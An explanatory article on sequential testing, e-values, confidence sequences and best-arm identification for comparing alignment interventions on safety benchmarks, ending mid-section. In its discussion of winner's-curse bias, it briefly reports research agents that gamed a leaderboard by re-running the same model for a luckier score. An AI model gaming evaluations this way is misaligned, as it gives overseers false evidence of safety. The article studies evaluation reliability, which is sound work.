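# Sequential testing and best-arm identification for allocating evaluation samples

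## Choosing the best of many candidate interventions from noisy scores

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding which of several options has the highest average score when every measurement is noisy. In sequential testing, the tester looks at results as they arrive and decides each time whether to stop or take another measurement. The options are called "arms" after the one-armed bandit, an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds can find out which one pays best only by playing them.

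AI developers face the same problem when they compare alignment interventions, which are changes to a model's training or set-up meant to make it behave more safely. An intervention might be a new training objective or a set of training examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer applies each intervention to a separate copy of the model, tests every copy on prompts from a safety benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a scoring rule), and counts how often each copy responds safely. Generating responses costs money and grading them often costs more, so the developer can collect only a limited number.

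AI agents can now propose interventions, so there are more to compare. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set five agents to work in parallel on each of ten failures, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score. The researchers compared the best of roughly 150 scores with human ideas. With that many candidates, it matters a good deal how an evaluator divides the samples among them and how far the top score can be trusted.

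### Pass rates and the running example

A *candidate* is an intervention, or the model that results from it. The bandit literature calls this an arm. A *sample*, which the literature calls a pull, is one scored evaluation of one candidate. Here, each sample is a single response, scored 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. Each candidate has a true pass rate $p$, the share of safe responses it would give over an endless supply of prompts. The evaluator sees only the share of safe responses among $n$ samples.

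How far can the observed rate stray from the true one? A single pass/fail sample has variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent samples divides the variance by $n$, and the square root of the result is the standard error of the pass rate:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model responds safely 65% of the time, its score on 100 samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 100} \approx 0.048$, or 4.8 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so this model will usually score between 56% and 74%. Halving that spread takes four times as many samples.

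Suppose an untreated model responds safely 65% of the time, and a developer has 16 candidate interventions. Twelve leave the rate at 65%, three raise it to 75%, and one raises it to 80%. The developer does not know any of these rates.

Taking 100 samples of each candidate, 1,600 in all, and picking the highest score selects the wrong candidate about 40% of the time, on a normal approximation. The standard error of the difference between the 80% candidate and a 75% candidate is $\sqrt{(0.16 + 0.1875)/100}$, or 5.9 points, which is more than the five points that separate them. Each of the three 75% candidates therefore has about a 20% chance of outscoring the best one. With 400 samples each, 6,400 in all, the chance of picking the wrong candidate is still about 11%.

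### Three errors

A *selection error* occurs when the procedure returns a candidate that is not the best, or not within a stated tolerance of the best. The tolerance can matter more than the sample size. If the developer accepts any candidate within five points of the best, a 75% candidate is acceptable, and the error rate of the 100-sample plan drops from about 40% to about 2%, because nearly all of its wrong picks were within that tolerance.

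A *false adoption* means accepting a candidate that does not beat the reference model (here the untreated one) by the margin the developer requires. If that margin is five points, picking a 75% candidate is a selection error but not a false adoption, because 75% is ten points above the untreated model's 65%. If all 16 candidates had instead left the rate at 65%, they would tie, so no choice among them could be a selection error, but adopting any of them would be a false adoption. A procedure that guarantees finding the best candidate therefore does not guarantee that this candidate beats the reference model by the required margin.

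False adoptions also become more likely as the number of tests grows. If the developer tests each candidate separately against the 65% baseline, with a rule that passes an ineffective candidate 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of the twelve ineffective candidates passes is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

Even when the procedure picks the right candidate, the winner's observed pass rate is too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to come top when chance has raised its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own best result is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". Their monitoring also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had re-run the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent's reasoning described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model", since a lucky re-run raises the leaderboard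 score without making the model safer.

### Gaps and the cost of equal sampling

A candidate's *gap*, written $\Delta_i$, is the best candidate's true pass rate minus its own. In the running example, the twelve ineffective candidates each have a gap of 0.15, and the three runners-up each have a gap of 0.05.

Gaps determine how many samples a comparison needs. The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so bringing the noise down to the size of a gap $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ samples. That is 44 for a gap of 15 points and 400 for a gap of five. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that the sum of these terms measures, up to a logarithmic factor, how hard it is to find the best candidate:

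$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates. The best candidate has no gap of its own, so they give it the smallest gap among the others. This makes sense, because the evaluator has to know its pass rate about as precisely as that of its closest rival.

Equal sampling gives every candidate as many samples as the closest comparison requires, even though easier comparisons need fewer. Audibert and colleagues note that its error probability therefore depends on $K$ divided by the square of the smallest gap. For the running example, the two quantities are as follows.

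| Candidates | True pass rate | Gap used | $1/\Delta^2$ | Share of $H$ | Share under equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.05 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.05 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 65% | 0.15 | 44 | 533 | 4,800 |
| **16** | | | | **about 2,130** | **6,400** |

Under equal sampling, three-quarters of the samples go to candidates that have no effect. An evaluator who could drop those candidates early would need about a third as many samples.

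That saving depends on how much the gaps vary. If the other fifteen candidates were all at 75%, $H$ would also be 6,400 and there would be no saving. Audibert and colleagues point out that with only two candidates, splitting the samples evenly is the best plan.

It would be a mistake to read 2,130 as the number of samples to order. Suppose the evaluator took the table literally and gave each ineffective candidate 44 samples and each of the other four 400. A pass rate from 44 samples has a standard error of about seven points, so each ineffective candidate would still have roughly a 2% chance of outscoring the best one, and in about one run in five at least one of the twelve would do so. Real procedures need some multiple of $H$, and the multiple depends on the procedure and on the error the evaluator will tolerate. What $H$ supplies is the scaling: halve all the gaps and the bill goes up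 fourfold. (Some authors leave the best candidate out of the sum, which gives 1,733 here.)

The evaluator does not know the gaps, so they cannot compute $H$ or the right allocation in advance. They have to use some of the samples they are trying to save to find out which candidates are weak.

### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

An evaluator can approach this in two ways. In the *fixed-confidence* setting, the evaluator chooses an error probability $\delta$ in advance, say 5%, and keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough to name a winner. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, require that the probability of returning any candidate other than the best be at most $\delta$, whatever the true means are, provided that one candidate is strictly the best. The guarantee therefore has to hold for gaps of one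 point as well as gaps of fifteen. Smaller gaps take more samples to resolve, so the evaluator does not know beforehand how many samples the evaluation will need.

In the *fixed-budget* setting, the evaluator chooses the total number of samples in advance, uses them, and names a winner at the end. The error probability depends on the gaps, so the evaluator cannot know it beforehand. This setting suits a team with a set allowance of GPU hours, while fixed confidence suits a decision where a wrong answer would do much more harm than a late one. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) describes fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop and fixed budget as a problem of how to divide resources.

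Theoretical results have differed on whether fixed confidence or fixed budget is harder. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) proves that fixed confidence is harder for two pass/fail candidates. For many candidates, *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* suggests that fixed budget is significantly harder unless the evaluator knows $H$. The latest result, in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026), limits that disadvantage to logarithmic factors, but does not claim that any single fixed-budget procedure is optimal on every problem. Logarithmic factors can still matter in practice. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.8, and a factor of that size would nearly triple the number of samples.

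### Origins

Sequential testing grew out of a complaint that fixed sample sizes waste observations. In Friedman's account, reproduced in Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a US Navy captain in the Second World War objected that statisticians comparing two projectile designs would prescribe a fixed number of paired firings, say 1,000, when a seasoned officer might see the answer long before the end. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and passed it to Abraham Wald, who published the resulting theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that for deciding between two fully specified hypotheses, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates as low. For comparisons among many options, Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking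 Means of Normal Populations*, replaced the usual question of whether several means are equal with the question of how they rank, and worked out the sample size, still fixed in advance, that gives a desired probability of a correct ranking.

The bandit problem has a different origin. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) describes a player with two coins of unknown bias who earns a dollar for every head and wants to earn as much as possible. The player never has to declare which coin is better, but each toss of the worse coin earns less on average than a toss of the better one.

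Identifying the best option is a different aim from getting good results during the test itself. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are the patients who need a cure, so each poor treatment does harm. A manufacturer testing formulas for a skin cream cares only about the formula that goes on sale. Benchmark testing resembles the skin cream trial, because an unsafe answer during a test does no more harm than a safe one, and only the candidate the developer finally chooses matters.

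Earning high rewards during sampling conflicts with recommending the best candidate at the end. Bubeck and colleagues compared a strategy's cumulative regret, the sum of the gaps over all samples taken, with its simple regret, the gap of the candidate it finally recommends. They proved that the tighter a strategy's guarantee on cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be in the worst case. A good reward-seeking strategy samples inferior candidates only a logarithmic number of times, which is too few to correct the error if the best candidate's early scores are low by chance. In the long run, its simple regret shrinks like a power of the number of samples, while that of equal sampling shrinks exponentially. On small and moderate budgets, though, Bubeck and colleagues found that reward-seeking strategies can still have lower simple regret than equal sampling.

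Robbins also warned that an experimenter who checks results as they arrive, and keeps sampling until a conventional significance test succeeds, is certain to reach significance eventually, even when there is no effect. An evaluator who wants to drop weak candidates early therefore needs methods that stay valid when results are checked repeatedly, such as confidence sequences and e-values.

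## Evidence that can be checked after every sample

An evaluator who compares a trained model with the untreated one usually reports a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally safe. If the evaluator computes the p-value only once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, and declares a difference when it is below 5%, the false-alarm rate is 5%.

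Testing more than once as samples accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator tests at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.3%. It would be 9.75% if the two results were independent, but the second test includes the data from the first. For normally distributed scores and equally spaced tests, the chance rises to 14% with five tests, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. As Robbins warned, an evaluator who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

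Researchers often check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to doing so. It also discusses a well-known study of "power posing", whose lead author later disavowed its conclusion and recalled that checking along the way "seemed like saving money". Checking early often does save money, so banning it is a poor remedy. An evaluator could plan ten looks and test each at 0.5%, but would then be limited to ten looks.

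### Wald's probability ratio test

Wald's test replaces the p-value with a running comparison of two hypotheses. Take the untreated model's 65% pass rate as the null hypothesis, the claim the evaluator is trying to refute, and 75% as the alternative. A safe response is more likely under the alternative, by a factor of 0.75/0.65 = 1.154. An unsafe response is less likely, by a factor of 0.25/0.35 = 0.714. The evaluator starts at 1 and multiplies by the matching factor after each response. The running product is the likelihood ratio:

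$$L_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}$$

where $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of the $i$-th response under the null and the alternative.

The evaluator accepts the alternative if $L_n$ rises to an upper limit, accepts the null if it falls to a lower one, and keeps sampling while it is between the two. For a false-alarm probability $\alpha$ and a probability $\beta$ of missing a real improvement, Wald's approximate limits are $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 10%, the limits are 18 and 0.105.

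By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs an average of about 100 responses if the true rate is 75%, and about 80 if it is 65%. A fixed-sample test with the same two error rates always needs about 180.

The test has two drawbacks for someone comparing interventions. The evaluator has to specify the size of the improvement in advance, without knowing whether a new training objective will add ten points or two. Wald's error rates also assume that the evaluator follows the planned stopping rule. Ramdas and colleagues contrast this with the later "power-one" tests of Darling and Robbins, which drop the lower limit and let the evaluator reject the null or give up at any time, without ever committing to a stopping rule.

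### Ville's inequality

Dropping the rule is safe because, when the null hypothesis is true, the next response multiplies the likelihood ratio by an expected factor of 0.65 × 1.154 + 0.35 × 0.714 = 1, whatever has happened so far. This makes the likelihood ratio a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value, given everything observed, equals its present value. In a *supermartingale*, the expected next value is equal or lower. A process of either kind that starts at 1 and never goes below zero behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays at fair or unfavourable odds, and cannot borrow.

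Such a gambler is unlikely ever to get rich. For any non-negative supermartingale $M_t$ that starts at 1, Ville proved in 1939 that

$$P\left(M_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is 20. If the null is true, an evaluator who checks after every response, for as long as they like, has at most a 5% chance of ever seeing the process reach 20.

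The proof takes a few lines. Choose a horizon of $n$ samples, and let $\tau$ be the first time that $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. Freeze the process at $\tau$. Before $\tau$ the frozen process moves as $M_t$ does, and afterwards it does not move at all, so its expected value never rises and is at most 1 at time $n$. In the runs that reached the threshold, its value is at least $1/\alpha$. In all the others, it is at least zero. Therefore

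$$1 \;\ge\; E\left[M_{\min(\tau,n)}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\tau \le n)$$

Multiplying through by $\alpha$ gives $P(\tau \le n) \le \alpha$. The bound is the same for every $n$, so it holds with no horizon.

The proof needs the "at least zero" step. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss will almost certainly be ahead at some point, but only with unlimited credit, which this step rules out.

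The inequality is slightly conservative because the process moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold when it crosses. Ramdas and colleagues regard this as a second-order effect.

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. An *e-process* is updated after each sample and is an e-value whenever the evaluator stops. Every supermartingale of the kind above is an e-process, but e-processes are more general. This matters when the null hypothesis covers so many distributions that no single bet can make money against all of them. The evaluator can then bet against each distribution separately and report the smallest fortune.

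An e-process falls when the evidence against the null weakens, which a running minimum p-value cannot show. Suppose an e-process climbs to 18 and has fallen back to 12 when the budget runs out. The evaluator can report an e-value of 12, or a p-value of 1/18 (0.056), because Ville's inequality covers the highest point reached. They cannot report 18 as an e-value, because an e-value's expected value under the null must be at most 1, and the expected value of the peak is higher.

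If more money arrives later, the evaluator continues from 12. This is justified because if each new batch of evidence has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier batches, then so does the product. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) calls it careless to cite Ville's inequality as the justification instead.

If the budget runs out while the e-value is still below 20, a randomized test can add a little power. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) strengthens Ville's inequality with one random draw when sampling ends. The evaluator draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects the null if the e-value is at least 20 times that number, so an e-value of 12 leads to rejection 60% of the time. The false-alarm rate stays within 5%, but two evaluators with identical data could reach opposite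 verdicts, which would be hard to defend in a decision about safety.

### Betting on paired items

It is usually better to run both models on the same prompts, so that differences in prompt difficulty affect both alike. On each prompt, the candidate wins if it responds safely and the reference model does not, loses in the opposite case, and otherwise ties. The score $X$ is $1$ for a win, $-1$ for a loss and $0$ for a tie. The null hypothesis is that the candidate wins no more often than it loses.

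The evaluator bets against the null. Before each item they choose a fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 of their current fortune to stake on a win, and the fortune after $n$ items is

$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda_i X_i)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a win multiplies the fortune by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Under the null hypothesis, the expected factor is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies. Eight wins without a loss are enough to pass 20, since $1.5^8$ is 25.6.

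Suppose the candidate wins on 15% of items, loses on 5% and ties on 80%. The logarithm of the evidence then grows on average by

$$0.15 \ln 1.5 + 0.05 \ln 0.5 = 0.026$$

per item. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so at average growth the evidence reaches the threshold after about 115 items. The size of the bet matters a good deal:

| Bet $\lambda$ | Factor for a win | Factor for a loss | Log growth per item | Items to reach 20 |
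|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 185 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.026 | 115 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | −0.019 | evidence shrinks |

The best bet is the win rate minus the loss rate, divided by their sum, which is 0.5 here. Using this bet is equivalent to Wald's test. Among the items on which the two models differ, the candidate wins 75%, against 50% if the models were equally safe. The likelihood ratios are therefore 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for a win and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for a loss. At $\lambda = 1$, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm", a single loss reduces the fortune to zero, and no later evidence can restore it.

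The number of items needed varies widely around 115. A fixed-sample test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting this difference needs about 170 items. The betting test usually finishes sooner, but an evaluator who wants the same 90% chance of reaching 20 has to be prepared to test roughly 240. If the candidate is no better than the reference, the evidence tends to shrink. With wins and losses at 10% each, its logarithm falls by an average of 0.029 per item. The evaluator can give up at any time without weakening the guarantee, but concluding that the candidate is no better requires a separate argument.

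The best bet depends on the win and loss rates, which nobody knows in advance. The evaluator may adjust $\lambda$ after every item, as long as each bet uses only earlier items. They can also hedge by dividing the dollar equally among bets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and adding up the three fortunes. The total is at least a third of what the best of the three would have made with the whole dollar, and making up that factor of three takes at most about 42 extra items in this example. The evaluator may not run all three bets and report only the most successful, because that would be choosing the bet after seeing the outcome.

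A developer who requires a minimum improvement can build it into the bet. For a margin of five points, the factor becomes $1 + \lambda(X - 0.05)$, and evidence of 20 now refutes the hypothesis that wins exceed losses by five points or less. Ties then count slightly against the candidate. In the example, the true advantage is ten points, which is only five above the margin. With a bet of 0.25, which is close to the best, the log evidence grows by 0.0067 per item and the test takes about 450 items instead of 115. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items, as the $1/\Delta^2$ scaling suggests.

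All of this assumes that, if the null hypothesis is true, the candidate's expected advantage on the next item, given the items so far, is no larger than the null allows. This is more likely to hold when items come in random order than when near-identical prompts are grouped together.

### Confidence sequences and what they cost

A test against one null hypothesis shows whether the candidate beats the reference, but an evaluator often wants to know by how much, or simply what one model's pass rate is. A fixed-sample 95% interval is no use to someone who keeps looking, for the same reason that a p-value is not. At any single sample size it has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. In a *confidence sequence*, the whole series of intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at every sample size at once. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) puts the difference down to where "for all $t$"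 stands: outside the probability for ordinary intervals, and inside it for confidence sequences:

$$P(\mu \in C_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build such a sequence out of tests. For every possible pass rate $m$ between 0 and 1, the evaluator plays a separate game against the hypothesis that the true rate is $m$. The fortune in each game is

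$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i(m)\,(X_i - m)\bigr)$$

where $X_i$ is now 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the bet $\lambda_i(m)$ may be negative, to back a true rate below $m$. The interval at time $t$ consists of every $m$ whose game has not reached $1/\alpha$. It can miss the true rate only if the fortune in the true rate's own game reaches $1/\alpha$, and by Ville's inequality that has probability at most $\alpha$.

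For example, suppose the evaluator bets in every game as if the true rate were 80%, and 80 of the first 100 responses are safe. The fortune in the 65% game is then about 226, so the evaluator rejects 65%. The fortune in the 70% game is only about 13, so 70% remains plausible. Although the evaluator played thousands of games on the same 100 responses, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because only one of those games tests the true rate.

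Betting on a single target like this gives a valid sequence, but its intervals never shrink to a point. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas let the bets depend on the mean and variance of the earlier scores. They also split the starting dollar in each game between a bet that the true rate is higher than $m$ and a bet that it is lower. In their simulations, the intervals were roughly as wide as those from older methods when scores had the largest possible variance, and clearly narrower when scores had low variance. Safety benchmarks should often benefit, because the scores of a model that responds safely 98% of the time have low variance.

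How much wider are the intervals than ordinary ones? Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a closed formula that makes the cost easy to see. For pass/fail scores, whose variance is at most 1/4, their "normal mixture" sequence is

$$\hat p_t \;\pm\; \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\left(\frac{t}{4}+\rho\right)\ln\frac{t/4+\rho}{\alpha^2\rho}}$$

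where $\hat p_t$ is the observed pass rate. The constant $\rho$, which the evaluator must choose in advance, sets the sample size at which the sequence is tightest relative to the noise. Setting it to 12.2 puts that point at 400 samples for a 95% sequence. The table compares the half-widths, in percentage points, for a model with an observed pass rate of 65%. Hoeffding's interval is a fixed-sample interval that assumes only that scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1.

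| Samples | Fixed-sample normal interval | Fixed-sample Hoeffding interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.3 | ±13.6 | ±16.3 |
| 400 | ±4.7 | ±6.8 | ±7.6 |
| 1,600 | ±2.3 | ±3.4 | ±3.9 |

Howard and colleagues express the same penalty in standard errors. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Theirs extends about 3.0 at the sample size it is tuned for, and about 3.6 at a hundred times that size. Since width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the ordinary interval takes between 2.3 and 3.4 times as many samples. Tuning for a smaller sample than the evaluator expects is a fairly minor mistake, because the penalty grows slowly beyond the tuned size.

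An evaluator who has fixed the number of samples in advance and will not look at the results before the end should use an ordinary confidence interval. Confidence sequences are useful when the right sample size depends on the results. For example, if one model turns out to be far better than another after 60 responses, the evaluator can drop the weaker one early.

### Trials on language models

Several recent papers apply these tools to language models, where grading is often the expensive part. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets an evaluator choose which item to grade next from a large pool. A small model first guesses the score on every item, and the evaluator then mostly grades items whose guesses are likely to be wrong. After each grade, the procedure averages the known and guessed scores, then adds a correction for the latest item, divided by the probability of having chosen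 it. Dividing by that probability keeps the estimate right on average even when some items are much more likely to be chosen than others, so the evaluator can use it in the betting game.

The target in *CELEUS* was a 95% interval five percentage points wide. The experiments used three standard benchmarks, one each for sentiment, general knowledge and news topics:

| Benchmark | Items in the pool | Standard betting method | CELEUS without guesses or targeted choice | CELEUS |
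|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method grades 54% to 62% fewer items than the baseline. The version in the middle column, which builds the interval the new way but picks items at random, achieves between 62% and 82% of that saving. The baseline is also anytime-valid, which makes the saving look larger than it would against a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who fixed the sample size could get a normal interval of the same width from about 1,540 graded items at most, or about 2,950 with Hoeffding's more cautious bound. The method saves only on grading, because it needs the evaluated model's response to every item in the pool before it starts.

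Zhou and colleagues also ran a synthetic test of Cer-Eval, an earlier method without anytime validity. Its intervals missed the true score in 16.1% of runs, against an intended rate of 5%, while those of CELEUS missed it in 2.1%. Repeated checking was one cause of Cer-Eval's excess misses. Another was that Cer-Eval uses the same graded items to divide the pool into groups and to compute the interval, which its theory does not allow for. A low miss rate at stopping is also weaker evidence than the proof, because it does not show that the intervals were right at every earlier point.

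Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' answers to predict which questions a new model would get right, and compared several ways of choosing the next question. On their synthetic benchmarks, choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive with the adaptive rules and sometimes better, even in a 500-question test where the evaluator knew the true probability of a correct answer to every question.

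In the betting game, a question with a small chance of selection produces a large correction when it is selected, so the evaluator must bet cautiously to avoid going bankrupt on it. In the game against a 65% score, the largest permitted bet is about 0.61 under uniform selection. If one question is a tenth as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform selection, the limit falls to about 0.09. Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as a preliminary version. Uniform random selection is simple and hard to get wrong, so it is a sensible default.

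Gao, in *Deadline-Valid Replay*, tested differences between ways of running a model instead of estimating one model's score. The study replayed stored outputs from Qwen2.5 models under time limits and compared four answering policies, such as answering at once or sampling several answers. It did so on four sets of tasks with three deadlines. An answer counted only if it was correct and on time. The apparent leader varied with the task and the deadline, but no comparison came close to the threshold of 20. The largest e-value was 3.675. (Correcting for all the comparisons in the grid would have raised the threshold to 1,440.)

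In a paired test, only the items on which the two systems differ count as evidence, and there were too few of them here for the choice of an e-value to matter. The comparison with the highest e-value used 120 prompts, and the two policies gave different results on only three. Even if one policy had won all three and the evaluator had staked everything each time, the e-value could not have exceeded $2^3 = 8$. An ordinary sign test on three wins out of three gives a p-value of 12.5%, which is not significant either.

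### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians would say that an evaluator doesn't need these methods. According to the *stopping rule principle*, the evidence that data provide about a pass rate does not depend on why the evaluator stopped collecting them. Suppose one evaluator planned to take ten responses and found seven safe. Another planned to continue until the third unsafe response, which came on the tenth try. If the true pass rate is $p$, the first result has probability $120\,p^7(1-p)^3$ and the second has probability $36\,p^7(1-p)^3$. The constants cancel when each evaluator combines the data with a prior distribution, so evaluators with the same prior end up with the same beliefs about $p$. But when they test against a true rate of 50%, the first evaluator gets a p-value of 17% and the second gets 9%.

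Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does not affect Bayesian inference when the prior expresses beliefs held before seeing any data. If true pass rates are distributed as the prior describes, then 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) contain the true rate 95% of the time under any stopping rule. However, this is an average over all the rates the prior allows, and at a particular rate the intervals can miss the true rate much more often.

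An evaluator with a flat prior might stop as soon as the posterior probability that one model is safer than the other passes 97.5%. In large samples, this is the same rule as stopping when a two-sided p-value falls below 5%. If the models are equally safe, checking ten times produces a false alarm 19% of the time, as before. A Bayesian can fairly defend the calculation, because a flat prior gives an exact tie zero probability. But that assumption makes the prior a poor choice for alignment interventions, many of which may have no effect.

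A better prior can satisfy both camps. In the running example, twelve of the sixteen interventions have no effect, so the evaluator might start with a 75% probability that a given candidate's pass rate is still 65%, and spread the remaining 25% over other rates. To bring the probability of "no effect" down to 5%, the data must favour an effect by a factor of 57. This factor, called the Bayes factor, is a likelihood ratio averaged over the alternatives. When the null is a single pass rate, the Bayes factor is a martingale of the kind Ville's inequality covers, so a candidate with no effect has at most a 1 in 57 chance of ever reaching the threshold, whether or not the prior was right. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the agreement breaks down when the null covers a range of distributions. They also warn that testing such nulls with convenient default priors quickly causes trouble, especially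 if the prior depends on the data.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a Bayesian stopping rule that evaluators can use now. Pilditch's software, written at the UK AI Security Institute, stops testing an item or a whole task once the credible interval (97% by default) is narrower than a chosen width. Stopping on precision is safer than stopping on a favourable result, because the evaluator does not wait for one side to pull ahead. Testing can also stop when further samples barely narrow the interval.

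Pilditch tried the rule in nine settings, covering three kinds of score, each at low, medium and high performance. Each setting used about 200 items with ten repetitions. The software ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials and recorded where the rule would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. The scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

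By those figures, stopping early would have changed the reported scores very little. They do not give a long-run error rate, because nine runs are too few to estimate one and the comparison is with the full run's score rather than the true score. The rule for single pass/fail items also uses a prior that depends on the data, so the stopping rule principle alone cannot justify the result. The warning from Ramdas and colleagues does not apply directly, because the prior is used here for estimation rather than testing.

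A precision rule can stop too early when a model's score is near either end of the scale. With a flat prior and a target width of five points, the rule requires about 1,900 samples for a model that passes half the time, but it stops after 81 safe responses in a row. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 44% chance of producing such a run, in which case the evaluator would finish without seeing a failure. Pilditch's software guards against this by treating intervals as five times wider when estimated performance is below 1%, though none of the nine settings was extreme enough to trigger the safeguard. The safeguard covers only the bottom of the scale because it is meant to catch rare successes at dangerous tasks. An evaluator who scores safe responses as 1 should reverse the scoring so that the safeguard applies to rare failures.

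## Successive elimination and racing: sampling until one candidate is left

An evaluator who keeps a confidence sequence for every candidate can drop one as soon as its interval lies entirely below the leader's. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) built the successive elimination algorithm on this idea in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. It is a fixed-confidence method, so the evaluator chooses the error probability $\delta$.

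### The algorithm

The evaluator starts with all $K$ candidates and works in rounds:

1. Take one sample of every surviving candidate. After $n$ rounds, each survivor has $n$ samples and an observed pass rate $\hat p_i$.
2. Compute the radius $c_n$, the distance that each interval extends on either side of the observed rate.
3. Find the leader, which is the survivor with the highest observed rate. Drop every candidate whose upper bound, $\hat p_i + c_n$, is below the leader's lower bound.
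4. If only one candidate is left, return it. Otherwise start another round.

Versions differ in the radius. A simple choice for scores between 0 and 1 is

$$c_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4Kn^2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

All survivors have the same number of samples, so they have the same radius $c_n$, and step 3 drops any candidate that trails the leader by more than $2c_n$. With 16 candidates and $\delta$ at 5%, this threshold is 57 points after 100 samples each, 20 after 1,000 and 7 after 10,000.

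### Why the best candidate survives

Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by $c$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nc^2}$. Putting in the radius above gives

$$P\left(|\hat p_i - p_i| \ge c_n\right) \le 2 \cdot \frac{\delta}{4Kn^2} = \frac{\delta}{2Kn^2}$$

This is the chance that one candidate's interval is wrong in one round. The chance that any interval is ever wrong is at most the sum of these terms over all candidates and rounds. Summing over the $K$ candidates cancels the $K$, and the sum of $1/n^2$ over all $n$ is $\pi^2/6$, so the total is $\delta\pi^2/12$, or about $0.82\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains its candidate's true rate in every round.

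When that happens, the evaluator can't drop the best candidate. They would drop it only if some candidate $j$ had a lower bound above the best candidate's upper bound. But $p_j$ is at least $j$'s lower bound, and the best candidate's true rate is at most its upper bound, so $j$ would have a higher true rate than the best candidate, which is impossible. The best candidate therefore survives every round, and if only one candidate is left, it is the best.

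The argument makes no use of the gaps, so the guarantee holds whatever they are.

### The cost in samples

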